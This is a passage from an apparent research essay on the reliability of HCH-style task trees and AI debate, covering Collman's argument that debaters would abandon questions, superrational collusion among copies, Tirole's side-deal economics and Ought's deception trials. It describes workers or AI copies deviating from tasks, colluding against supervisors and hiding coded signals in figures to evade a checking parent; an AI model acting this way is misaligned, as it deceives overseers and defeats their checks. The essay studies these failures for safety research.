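Udell answered that an early system could be meek and work on whatever people asked, even when they asked the wrong thing. A later system could help them ask better questions. The commenter didn't object to this aim but didn't see how HCH would achieve it. People trust HCH because it imitates a person, and a meek version would have to stop imitating that person whenever the person would leave the task. The temptation to leave might also come suddenly. A worker who never had a reason to deviate may have an obvious one if the task is to supply the last piece of a powerful new AI system.

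### The question-ignoring argument

Joe Collman, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a similar problem for debates, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge's verdict trains them. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, he imagines a debate about the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes something people could do at once to make the world much safer, and argues that the judge should therefore choose his answer. Collman expects Bob to win, for these reasons:

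1. A judge who cares about consequences is always implicitly asking which decision would be best for the world, according to the judge's own values.
2. Once the stakes are high enough, the judge will act on that question instead of the instruction to pick the best answer.
3. With perfect debaters the stakes are always high, because the best information they could offer is so valuable.
4. That information usually has nothing to do with the question.
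5. The judge has already read Bob's information, so the verdict matters mainly for its effect on future answers. Bob can argue that choosing him will train the debaters to be more useful.

Bob could write "4" and then add his advice. But if answers have a length limit, even the "4" takes up space that he could use for something more valuable.

Collman was more than 99 per cent confident that this problem arises with perfect debaters and human judges who care about consequences. He was about 70 per cent confident that he hadn't missed an easy fix and that the problem couldn't safely be ignored in practice. He expected it to appear gradually, some time after the system became better than its users at choosing what to ask next. The debaters would first clarify questions, then extend them and add other material, and finally ignore the questions.

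One reader pointed out that a judge can use Bob's advice and still rule that "4" is correct. Collman agreed, and said this was why his argument relied on training. Another reader thought the judge would have to see the verdict as a choice about what kind of agent to be, and suggested finding a judge who didn't. Collman replied with an example in which someone in a burning building asks when to have lunch. One debater warns of the fire and the other says one o'clock, and a judge needs no special theory to reward the warning.

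The first reader also objected to Collman that if rewarding such answers is bad, a rational judge will see this and refuse, and if it is good, there is no problem. Collman answered that rewarding them is sometimes right, which makes it harder to notice when a debater has manipulated the judge into doing it wrongly. Likewise, if workers in a tree never leave the task for good reasons, an off-task answer is a clear warning sign. But a town that has just benefited from the message about the brakes will find the next off-task message harder to dismiss.

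### From the judge to the worker

Collman left trees for later posts because he found the role of human motives in them less clear. His claim that people put their values before their instructions when enough is at stake seems to apply to workers as much as to judges. But the stakes are always high for a judge, because perfect debaters always have something momentous to offer, while they are probably low for a leaf worker counting the people over seventy near a bus route. The claim is more plausible for the worker at the root of an enormous tree, who can draw on the findings of billions of others.

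As in a debate, the most useful thing a worker could say may well be unrelated to the question. But a leaf's message reaches only one parent, who may ignore it, so abandoning the task is less valuable far down the tree.

The part about training changes most, because the idealised tree involves no training. But the worker has a more direct reason to abandon the question. A judge reads both answers whichever one wins, whereas a parent reads only what the child sends, so a worker who wants the parent to know about the brakes has to mention them in the answer. In iterated amplification, workers might also abandon the question to influence the training of the next assistant.

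### Keeping workers on the question

One objection is that the judge can wait, since anything the debaters know will still be available when somebody asks the right question. Collman replied that delay causes large losses. He roughly estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars out of reach every second, and he thought the expected loss from neglecting existential risks was far greater. A debater could persuade a judge to hurry by pointing this out. Even a cautious judge might prefer a suggestion for making debates safer to the answer to an arithmetic problem. Waiting is harder still in the basic tree, where a worker answers only once, so a leaf who says nothing about the brakes has to hope that somebody else will ask.

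Collman also considered judges who follow rules whatever the consequences, and called the ideal candidate "Kant 2.0". Such a judge might still be open to persuasion, and might give out dangerous information because the rules required an answer. A second judge could filter out dangerous answers, but Collman doubted that any human would follow the rules in every situation. He was also fairly sure that people wouldn't want a system based on the values of someone who did.

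An extra agent could argue for the rules, but Collman thought this would be unreliable. If a persuasive argument for the rules existed, perfect debaters would expect to lose by breaking them and would answer the question even without the extra agent. In a tree of copies, all of this depends on one person's choice. If Hugh follows his instructions under pressure, every copy will do the same under the same pressure.

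Collman thought that restricting answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list, removed most of the problem in practice. But this works well only when people know the possible answers in advance. Other questions might take twenty rounds to answer, and sometimes the only safe reply is that the question rests on a misunderstanding. A leaf who can send only a number can't mention the brakes but can still send a false number. A worker who must name a city can't write "42", but might name an absurd city to make the parent investigate. Copies would be good at this, since each knows what would make him suspicious.

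The last possibility is to judge each step of a debate separately. A judge who sees only about 1,000 characters from each debater may see the conclusion that it should break the rules, but not the argument for it. Collman thought the judge would then probably carry on as instructed, though he was wary of claiming that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a well-trained judge in 1,000 characters.

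The basic tree already works somewhat like this, because parents receive answers without the reasoning behind them. But copies have more reason to trust a bare conclusion from each other. If Hugh reads "drop this question and report the brakes" from a copy of himself, he knows that somebody with his values thought about it and decided to desert. Unless he suspects that something has converted the copy, he can expect he would have decided the same. Suppose a parent forwards such a conclusion one time in ten when it comes from a stranger, and eight times in ten when it comes from a copy. At depth six, the stranger's message has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the final answer, compared with 26 per cent for the copy's.

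### Acting together without a message

Copies of one person can abandon the task at the same time without thinking about each other. A reason that is enough by itself to make one copy leave will do the same to every copy who meets it in the same circumstances, so each copy who learns about the brakes reports them.

Copies can also carry out a plan that would be pointless for one copy alone. Suppose copies of Hugh fill all nine leaf positions in the bus tree, each reports whether the evidence favours a change, and the tree uses majority voting at both levels. All the evidence favours a change, but Hugh thinks a change would be cruel to the drivers. The other leaves would outvote a single false no, so a copy who expects the others to be honest has no reason to lie. But if he expects all nine to reason as he does, he can expect nine false answers, and the company will keep its contract.

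The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983) called this kind of reasoning superrational in *Dilemmas for Superrational Players*. In the prisoner's dilemma he discussed, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does. But two players who are certain to make the same choice can only get $3 each or $1 each, so Hofstadter thought they should cooperate.

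Cooperating can earn more on average even when the two players' choices aren't certain to match. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating earns more when s is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Hofstadter had twenty friends play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57. His friends all had the same instructions and knew it, but they were different people and didn't reason alike.

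Philosophers disagree about whether even perfect copies should cooperate. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) compares the game to a puzzle in which a very good predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if they expect the player to take the box and leave the thousand dollars beside it. Lewis would take both the box and the thousand dollars, because his choice can't change what is already in the box. He would also defect against a copy, because his choice doesn't cause the copy's.

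The town's decision depends on Hugh's opinion about a disputed question in decision theory. If he agrees with Lewis, each leaf will see that his own lie changes nothing, and the plan fails. If he agrees with Hofstadter, all nine may lie.

The plan also requires each copy to know that the other workers are copies, as workers in HCH do, and to expect that they have encountered the same reason. Every copy starts with Hugh's beliefs from before the work began, but the other copies don't learn a fact that one leaf finds in a file unless somebody passes it on. Suppose each leaf independently has a 30 per cent chance of encountering a reason that makes him lie, and the rest truthfully report yes. The company then keeps its contract about 12 per cent of the time. If the chance is 70 per cent, the company keeps it about 88 per cent of the time.

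Each copy must also know which answer would help, and narrow questions can hide this. A leaf who counts elderly residents may share Hugh's concern for the drivers without knowing whether a high or a low number would protect them. Finally, the copies need one obvious plan. If some try to keep the company while others try to get the town to run the buses itself, they may undermine each other. More complicated arrangements, such as a favour now for a favour later, usually require communication.

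Workers who receive the same question meet all these conditions most easily. This is awkward for an organiser who uses voting, because a vote needs several workers to answer the same question.

### What a shared reason does to a vote

The earlier figure of 0.03 per cent for a three-person vote, with ε at 1 per cent and perfect recognition, assumed that workers fail independently. Suppose instead that one deviation in ten comes from a reason that makes all three copies deviate together. Each worker still deviates 1 per cent of the time, but 0.1 per cent of the time all three do so together. Each deviates independently the other 0.9 per cent of the time, so the chance that two or more deviate for unrelated reasons is about 3 × 0.009², or 0.024 per cent. The group therefore fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as before.

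| Share of deviations with a common reason | Three workers vote | Five workers vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Extra voters protect only against independent failures. If each copy deviates with probability ε and a share c of deviations have a common reason, the failure rate can't fall below cε, however many copies vote. Going from three voters to five makes independent failures about thirty times rarer, but it hardly lowers the total failure rate when one deviation in ten has a common reason.

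The effect on a larger task depends on how many workers share the reason. In the earlier example, thirty workers answered ten questions in threes, and the whole task failed about 0.3 per cent of the time. If a shared reason can arise separately for each question, the task fails about 1.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single worker. If one reason makes all thirty workers abandon the task at once, it fails only about 0.34 per cent of the time, but when that happens every answer is wrong. Comparing two trees of copies wouldn't reveal the failure, because the workers in both would abandon the task for the same reason.

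An organiser might try to make copies disagree by giving them different sources or by wording the question in several ways. This helps when the reason for abandoning the task came from one source or phrase, but not when it came from a belief Hugh already held.

### Staffing the tree with several people

Kosoy suggested imitating a whole research community, which addresses this more directly. The imitation could learn the group's behaviour as a whole, or separate imitations could communicate through something like a forum. She didn't want to include the whole world, because she thought a hostile AI would probably get in.

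The commenter likewise thought that any real version of HCH would copy a group of researchers, along with their software and outside advisers, and suggested that the H should stand for "human process". Udell accepted that a group with its own rules might resist dangerous ideas better than one person.

If every worker position in the tree holds a copy of the same committee, the members of each copy can argue with each other before they answer. But three copies of that committee can still fail together, so a vote among them adds little. To make the vote useful, the organiser has to give the question to three different people or three different committees.

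A vote among three different people restores the 0.03 per cent failure rate if the reasons that persuade every copy of Hugh persuade other people only by chance. But people in the same profession share training, friends and fashionable ideas. If half of those reasons would persuade anyone in the profession, the rate falls only from 0.12 to about 0.08 per cent. A true emergency might persuade almost everyone to abandon the task, but in that case the asker may want them to.

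Different people may also find it harder than copies do to recognise each other's good answers, because copies tend to approach a question in the same way. Ann may misunderstand Ben, for example. With ε at 1 per cent, as in the example, mixing different people lowers reliability overall if it lets a lone deviator win the vote more than about 3 per cent of the time.

Mixing also changes a small chance of total failure into a larger chance of partial failure. Suppose one person in a hundred would betray the task given the chance, and the tree holds a thousand separate votes. A tree of copies has a 99 per cent chance of containing no traitors and a 1 per cent chance of being made up entirely of traitors. If three people drawn independently from a large population take each vote, each vote has only a 0.03 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of the thousand fails is about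 26 per cent. Mixed staffing is better if the root can tolerate one bad answer, but if one bad answer would ruin the whole task, an organiser who can't improve ε is safer with copies of a single person.

### An assistant in place of a person

Collman gave another reason to be cautious about applying his argument to trees. He quoted Zhu's warning, in an account of Christiano's research agenda, that HCH "should not be visualized as having humans in the box". Developers amplify an assistant that they have trained to be corrigible, or open to correction, so an argument about what a human with ambitions for the world would do might not apply to it.

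Corrigibility could remove the motive for many desertions. Hugh may slant the evidence because he thinks he knows what is good for the drivers. A corrigible assistant would instead tell the town about the drivers and let it decide. If asked for the capital of France, the assistant could answer "Paris" and add that something urgent had come up.

But a strict length limit may leave the assistant no room for both an answer and a warning. In the commenter's example, where any answer except "42" dooms the world, the assistant would then have to decide whether helping means doing the task or doing what the asker would want.

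Collman thought much would depend on the details of the assistant. The commenter, too, had seen no argument that iterated amplification would produce an assistant that stays on the task. If the assistant learns by imitating people, it may also learn to abandon the task when they would. If every worker is a copy of that assistant, they will all share any flaw in its idea of helpfulness, and the flaw will appear whenever a question triggers it.

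## A side deal between two workers in a hierarchy

Copies of one person may abandon a task together simply because they think alike. Two people with different aims need another reason to help each other, most obviously payment. Economists have studied such side deals since the 1980s, mostly in firms where one employee checks another and both may gain by deceiving the owner.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), the economist Jean Tirole analysed a three-level hierarchy. The worker at the bottom does the work, the owner at the top can't watch it, and a supervisor between them finds out what the owner can't see. In Tirole's revised version, published in 1986, output depends on the worker's effort and on how productive the worker happens to be. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of that productivity, and can hide the proof but can't forge it.

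### The price of silence

Suppose a mechanic services twenty buses a week. The job takes 20 hours in an easy week and 40 in a hard one, and half of all weeks are easy. The mechanic values an hour of his time at £20. The owner can't tell an easy week from a hard one, and has to pay £800 every week because the mechanic would refuse a hard week for less. In an easy week, the mechanic therefore gets £400 for hours he didn't work.

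A supervisor costs £40 a week and finds proof in half of the easy weeks, which is a quarter of all weeks. With proof, the owner pays the mechanic only £400. An honest supervisor therefore saves the owner £100 a week on average, or £60 after wages. In a simplified version of Tirole's model, the moves come in this order:

1. The owner announces how the pay of both will depend on the supervisor's report.
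2. The mechanic learns whether the week is easy. The supervisor finds proof or finds nothing, and the mechanic knows which.
3. The mechanic may offer the supervisor a payment that the owner can't see.
4. The supervisor produces the proof or claims to have found none.
5. The owner pays both of them according to the announced rules.

If the supervisor earns a flat wage, he gains no money by being honest, so even a small bribe is enough to keep him silent. If the owner pays a reward R for proof, the bribe has to be larger than R. The mechanic will pay up to £400 for silence, so a deal is possible whenever R is below £400. The owner therefore has to set the reward at £400 to be sure of an honest report.

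Matching the side deal is expensive for the owner, who in a proven easy week pays £400 to the mechanic and £400 to the supervisor. The total is the £800 the mechanic would have received anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme and note that it leaves the owner no better off.

The owner could recover the money by charging the supervisor £60 a week for the job. The supervisor would then lose £60 in three weeks out of four, gain £340 in the fourth and still average £40. But Tirole's supervisor dislikes risk and would want extra pay for such an uneven income. The possibility of a bribe therefore costs the owner money even if nobody pays one. Tirole points out that the supervisor and the worker don't necessarily gain either, because an owner who expects them to collude will offer them less.

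The owner can outbid the mechanic more cheaply if the mechanic can offer only favours, not money. If each pound's worth of trouble the mechanic takes is worth 40p to the supervisor, his best offer is worth £160. A £160 reward in one week out of four averages £40 a week, which is the supervisor's ordinary wage. The owner could therefore pay the whole wage in rewards and keep the £60 saving, less whatever extra the supervisor wants for the uneven income.

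The reward mustn't be too high, though. If it were £500, the mechanic could let the supervisor expose him, lose £400 and ask for £450 of the reward. Kofman and Lawarrée therefore assume that the reward never exceeds what the worker would lose if exposed.

The owner's problem is harder when the supervisor can invent evidence as well as hide it. In Tirole's 1985 version, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty, and this report is the owner's only evidence. If the engineer can report any number, he and the worker will choose the one that earns them the most in total and split the money. Their joint income doesn't depend on the true number of faults, so neither has any reason to reduce the faults. Tirole concludes that the owner would do better not to hire the engineer.

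### A second supervisor

Kofman and Lawarrée credit Tirole's 1986 paper as the first study of bribes in such a hierarchy, but point out that he doesn't allow a second supervisor. In their model, the owner sends two supervisors at once, and both learn the truth. If their reports agree, the owner neither rewards nor punishes them. If the reports differ, the owner rewards the supervisor with proof and punishes the other.

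The mechanic now has to bribe both supervisors, and he won't spend more than £400 in total, so each can expect at most £200. Suppose the reward and the punishment are each worth £210. The first figure in each cell is the first supervisor's gain, and the second is the other's.

| | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| First tells the truth | £0, £0 | £210, −£10 |
| First lies | −£10, £210 | £200, £200 |

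Each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. In general, this holds when the punishment is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe. Both supervisors then report honestly, so the owner never pays the reward. The two cost £80 a week in wages and save £100, so the owner is £20 a week better off.

This also avoids an endless series of supervisors watching supervisors, since the two watch each other. But it works only if they can't communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée say collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. Two copies of one person might collude without communicating. If they reason as Hofstadter recommended, they will compare £200 each with nothing and both lie.

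To save money, the owner might send the second supervisor only some of the time and raise the punishment to compensate. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this fails if the owner always tells the supervisors who is first and who is second, or never does. It can work if the owner sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second, without letting the worker know. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has lied can collect the reward for exposing that colleague, so he will demand a large bribe to keep quiet. The worker has already paid one bribe and can't tell whether he is facing such a supervisor, so he can no longer profit from the deal.

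Harsher punishment for the worker can also backfire. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) found in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that it raises the bribe the worker may offer. If the mechanic also had to pay a £200 fine for a proven easy week, silence would be worth £600 to him, and the owner would have to raise the supervisor's reward too. Kofman and Lawarrée distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are honest but expensive.

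*Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, a dissertation on the same trade-off, finds that when employees can collude easily, adding a control can reduce the combined payoff of the owner and the employees even though expected output rises. Tirole argues that an extra layer between owner and worker loses information even without collusion, especially if the people in that layer gain little from doing their job well. A second supervisor at the same level as the first helps because their reports can contradict each other, but one placed above the first may see only what the first chooses to pass on.

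### The parent as supervisor

In a task tree, a parent who checks a child's answer has the role of supervisor, and the grandparent who relies on the result has the role of owner. Suppose the leaf who looks up rival prices in the bus tree reports £2.5 million, and the cost worker then finds a letter in which the rival offers £2.1 million. The cost worker has no preference about the buses, but is willing to hide the letter in return for a bribe.

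The company would pay that price through the leaf. Outbidding it makes sense only when the truth is worth more to the town than the lie is to those who benefit from it. Changing operator would save the town £200,000 a year. If the contract earns the company £150,000 a year, the town can offer the cost worker slightly more than a year's profit for the letter and still come out ahead. If the contract earns the company £250,000 a year, matching the bribe would take more than the town saves in a year.

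The letter also has to be hard to forge. If the town paid for every lie a parent exposed, a dishonest parent could frame an honest leaf or threaten to. A pointer to the rival's letter would let the root check the letter itself. The cost worker would then resemble Tirole's 1986 supervisor, who can hide evidence but can't make it up. If the root sees only the cost worker's summary, the cost worker is more like the engineer, who can report any number.

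A parent can also help a deviator without hiding anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal in which the supervisor agrees not to look. The cost worker could leave the leaf's sources unopened. It has only minutes to read three answers, so this would be hard to tell from an ordinary lack of time.

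How the town pays its leaves could limit such deals. Tirole suggests that organisations often give a supervisor a fixed sum to divide among subordinates because praising everyone then gains the subordinates nothing. If the cost worker has £300 to share among three leaves, a dishonest leaf can get more only if another leaf gets less. The cost worker can still favour one leaf in return for a share of the money. Tirole acknowledges this weakness.

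### What a deal needs

Two workers who want to make a deal need a way to communicate, something to exchange and some reason to keep their promises. Tirole found many favours that people in ordinary organisations can exchange. Workers can spare a foreman complaints and strikes, defence contractors can hire the officials who dealt with them, and in some countries doctoral students write papers for their advisers. He preferred these examples to cash because cash leaves evidence, while a contractor can say it hired the official for his talent.

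Tirole also cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and had quieter workshops as a result. The foremen may simply have sympathized with the workers. Tirole counts affection as something people can exchange in a side deal, so his theory fits many cases but is harder to test.

Courts won't enforce such promises, so the people involved usually rely on meeting again. Suppose the mechanic and the supervisor split the £400 evenly, and the mechanic pays after the supervisor has kept quiet. By breaking his promise, the mechanic saves £200 now but loses all later deals, each worth £200 to him. If the chance of another deal after each one is δ, those later deals are worth 200δ/(1 − δ) on average. That is more than £200 only if δ is above one half. Moving supervisors around often enough would keep δ below that.

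Tirole thought this explained why organisations rotate their managers and hire outside consultants. He gave anonymous reviewing at academic journals as another example, because the author and the referee have no continuing relationship. Workers in basic HCH similarly deal with each other only once.

| Kind of tree | Ways to communicate | Things to exchange | Reasons to keep a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
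| Basic HCH | One question down and one answer up | A favourable report or a place in the parent's answer | Shared values, but no later meeting |
| Different people hired once | The same | Also money or jobs, if they can identify each other | Conscience, or contact outside the tree |
| Strong HCH | Conversations, and links between children | Favours over several messages | Threats to stop cooperating, if the other can't undo them |
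| A tree with shared memory | Notes that other branches can read | Help for later workers | A record of who kept earlier promises |
| Permanent staff | All of these, plus private contact | Money, promotion and friendship | Repeated dealings and reputation |

A parent and child in basic HCH can still try to bargain. The cost worker might write, "Support a high price for the rival, and I'll tell the root about the drivers." The leaf can accept by sending the false price. But the leaf never sees what the cost worker tells the root, and can't punish a broken promise. The leaf might try to tie the price to the message by writing that the rival's price is high because it includes compensation for the drivers. That would make it somewhat harder for the cost worker to use the figure without passing on the message.

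Strong HCH gives workers more opportunity to bargain, but the parent has an advantage over its child. If the parent breaks a promise and the child refuses to continue, the parent can return to an earlier pointer and talk to the child as it was before the breach. The child won't remember being cheated, so its threat to stop cooperating does little to deter the parent. Two children whom the parent has put in touch are more equal, provided neither can rewind the other.

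Siblings in basic HCH have no direct link. In a comment on Christiano's definition of HCH, Vaniver noted that workers in different branches might therefore prove the same lemma thousands of times. A shared memory would avoid the repetition, but it would also give workers a way to find partners for a side deal. Vaniver also suggested that Hugh could pass down the whole chain of questions that led to the current one, to keep workers from returning to the same questions in a loop. A deviator could use that chain to learn what the final decision is and who might want to influence it.

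### A code in ordinary answers

Two leaves who agreed on a code before joining the tree may be able to pass messages through their honest parent. Suppose both want the company to keep the contract. One has to find the cost of the changeover and the other the rival's price. The true figures are £100,000 and £2.1 million a year, against the company's £2.4 million. Neither wants to risk a large lie, but each would exaggerate by £110,000 if the other did too. Together, the two lies would make changing appear to cost £2.42 million.

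The two leaves have agreed that a figure ending in 617 means "I'm here, and I've added my share." The first leaf reports a changeover cost of £210,617. The cost worker unknowingly passes on the signal when it asks the second leaf, "The changeover would cost £210,617 a year. What would other operators charge on top of that?" The second leaf recognises the ending and reports £2.21 million.

This works only if the cost worker reads the first answer before writing the second question, has some reason to quote that answer, and copies the part that carries the code. Rounding the figure to "about £210,000" would erase the code. Paraphrasing would erase a code that depended on the choice or order of words, but it might leave an exact figure unchanged. A pointer to a document works better for the conspirators, because a parent can pass on the whole document without opening it, leaving every digit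 intact.

The code also has to be unlikely to appear by accident. Suppose one sibling in a hundred is a conspirator who always sends the signal. If the signal is an even number, half of all honest answers will match it too, so a leaf who sees one can be only about 2 per cent sure of having found an ally. If the signal is a particular three-digit ending, an honest answer matches one time in a thousand, and the leaf can be about 91 per cent sure. A longer code makes accidental matches rarer, but an annual cost given to the last pound may look odd.

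The signal weakens further with distance. If each worker who relays the figure preserves its ending 80 per cent of the time, the ending reaches a sibling 80 per cent of the time but a cousin only 51 per cent of the time, because three workers have to preserve it. Three digits are also too few to explain a new plan to a stranger, so the conspirators need to have met before or be copies who would each think of the same code.

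The town could have every parent round figures before quoting them, which loses little when the decision depends on £200,000. Rounding would lose more if the workers were proving a theorem or checking an account, where a single digit may matter. Sending out all the subquestions at once, the defence already suggested against sideways recruitment, would close this channel completely.

### Interests or credit

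All of this assumes that the people in a hierarchy want different things. In the 2022 debate about HCH, Wei Dai and John Wentworth disagreed about how far differing interests explain the failures of real organisations. Wei Dai argued that economic theories of the firm depend on them. If everyone had the same interests, most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist when independent contractors could trade with each other. A tree of copies should then avoid many of the problems that companies have.

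Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same research. He thought a major difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution produced a good or bad result. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but he expected information to matter at least as much. People learn from prices what is scarce and what is worth making, and they would need to know this even if they all shared one goal.

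Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Everyone trusted the others to report their risks honestly, and the charge still removed most of the negotiation. At work, the same person had seen colleagues name a price for staying late or moving a desk, and the price sometimes revealed a burden nobody else had noticed.

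Wei Dai agreed that prices can help people who share a goal. But people with different goals have a reason to misstate their prices, which prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. He added that detailed, labour-intensive work isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour. He asked why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough, and how Wentworth could tell this from real organisations, since everyone in them has some incentive to claim credit.

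Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly weren't trying to claim credit unfairly, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He accepted that very large organisations find it hard to keep out people who do try. His start-ups are weak evidence about copies of one person, since twenty colleagues differ in knowledge and habits even when they share the same aims. But they suggest that some coordination problems remain even without selfish motives.

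Another commenter proposed devoting 90 or 99 per cent of a tree's work to incentives, surveillance and training. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do this work itself, and that this work was about as hard as the problem the tree was meant to solve.

If differing interests cause most failures, a tree with one dissenter should work almost as well as a tree with none, except where the dissenter has influence. The dissenter would have nobody to collude with unless another worker can be bribed. If credit assignment is the main problem, one dissenter can do more harm, because honest workers' mistakes make the dissenter's actions harder to detect.

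Suppose the deviator always gives a wrong answer and each honest worker gives one 10 per cent of the time. An investigator finds every wrong answer and accuses, at random, one of the workers who gave them. The investigator will pick the deviator 57 per cent of the time in the bus tree and 9 per cent of the time in a tree of 111 workers. If honest workers are wrong only 1 per cent of the time, these figures rise to 94 and 61 per cent.

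Tirole's remedy also depends on solving this problem. An owner can outbid a bribe only by knowing which report deserves the reward, and in the garage the proof shows which one does. In a large tree, the root may learn years later that the decision was bad and still not know which of a hundred answers was at fault, so a supervisor who expects never to be found out has little reason to refuse a deal.

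## Trials with human workers and people paid to mislead them

Most of the failure rates so far have been illustrative, but Ought measured some in trials where each person saw one piece of a problem while somebody tried to mislead them. These are the closest human tests of a task tree under attack, although the attacker was never one of the tree's workers. Deceivers supplied evidence and arguments from outside the tree, and the workers inside were supposed to judge that material honestly.

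### Trees without a deceiver

Even honest groups found the work hard. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions in late 2018, each with seven to ten people from AI research organisations. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

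In a parallel trial, people took turns working on mathematical puzzles. Each had ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four. Ought thought that its groups could learn to answer the reading questions reliably with more time and practice. But if a tree of honest workers often fails to finish, the deceiver may not have caused a failure in a tree that includes one.

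### Two experts and a judge who can't read the text

In 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and asked them to choose between answers that experts had given. It expected this to be easier, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a reviewer thinks of a music album but can read only 650 characters, less than the whole review. Two experts have read all of it. One gives an honest answer, and the other tries to make the judge accept a plausible wrong one.

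The judge can ask the experts up to six questions. Both experts answer each question, and a different judge decides which answer is honest, with the same reading limit and the same right to ask more questions. Eventually some judge has to choose without asking anything. The experts may argue as they like, but they can't invent a quotation or misstate its source.

These trees grew quickly. If every judge asks six questions, a tree with three levels below the root needs 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without producing an answer at the root. Ought then tried a version that needs only four judges at three levels, because the two experts agree on a single path to explore and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This resembles the search for a disagreement between two trees.

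Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing. One strategy was to ask both experts which parts of each answer were likely to be misleading. But many of the strategies worked only for album reviews or the game's particular rules, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time. Judges also misread questions, and a simple mistake like this could let the malicious expert win. Ought began to consider giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote. It said at the time that it had not shown that the method worked reliably.

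### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which describes a trial with much smaller trees. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if the claim was false. Another expert chose quotations from the review to rebut the argument.

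Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, smaller claims supported the main one, and quotations supported each smaller claim. Some judges rated how well the quotations supported one of the smaller claims, and others rated the main claim, assuming all the smaller ones were true. A depth-2 argument therefore needs only one level of judges below the root.

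At least four people rated each step from 0 to 100 per cent. The organisers rejected a claim if any step failed. They analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 ratings.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median rating was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows the results after the organisers had chosen how to combine the ratings at each depth. Among the settings that made more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true, they took the one that accepted the most true claims.

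| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the organisers chose the settings after seeing the data. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. At depth 2, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought said the results didn't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had slightly more text to read.

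### Why Ought called the method brittle

People rated the same step very differently, so accuracy depended heavily on how the organisers combined the ratings. At depth 2, accuracy was 67 per cent when they used roughly the lowest rating for each step and required it to be above 29 per cent. It fell to 59 per cent when they used the 25th-percentile rating and required more than 50 per cent, and to 55 per cent with the median rating and a threshold of 75 per cent. Few settings gave good results, and nobody knew in advance which ones would.

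Using the lowest rating probably helped because judges were too trusting. The average rating for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the expert who wrote the claim knew it was false.

Ought examined nine false claims that got past the judges under one setting. In eight cases, they hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Its smaller claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The rebutting expert could only quote the review, so they couldn't point out that nothing linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics.

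Another argument was for the false claim that a film was about high-school activists. Its evidence was a quotation in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. Ought describes such cases as ones where the false claim has a probability above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the whole review. The evidence against the claim may be spread over 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could contain only 200. The cost worker's choice of three towns that had overspent was misleading in the same way.

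Ought also examined twelve true claims that the judges rejected. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, two paragraphs together showed that a film was avant-garde, but no single sentence stated it. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections.

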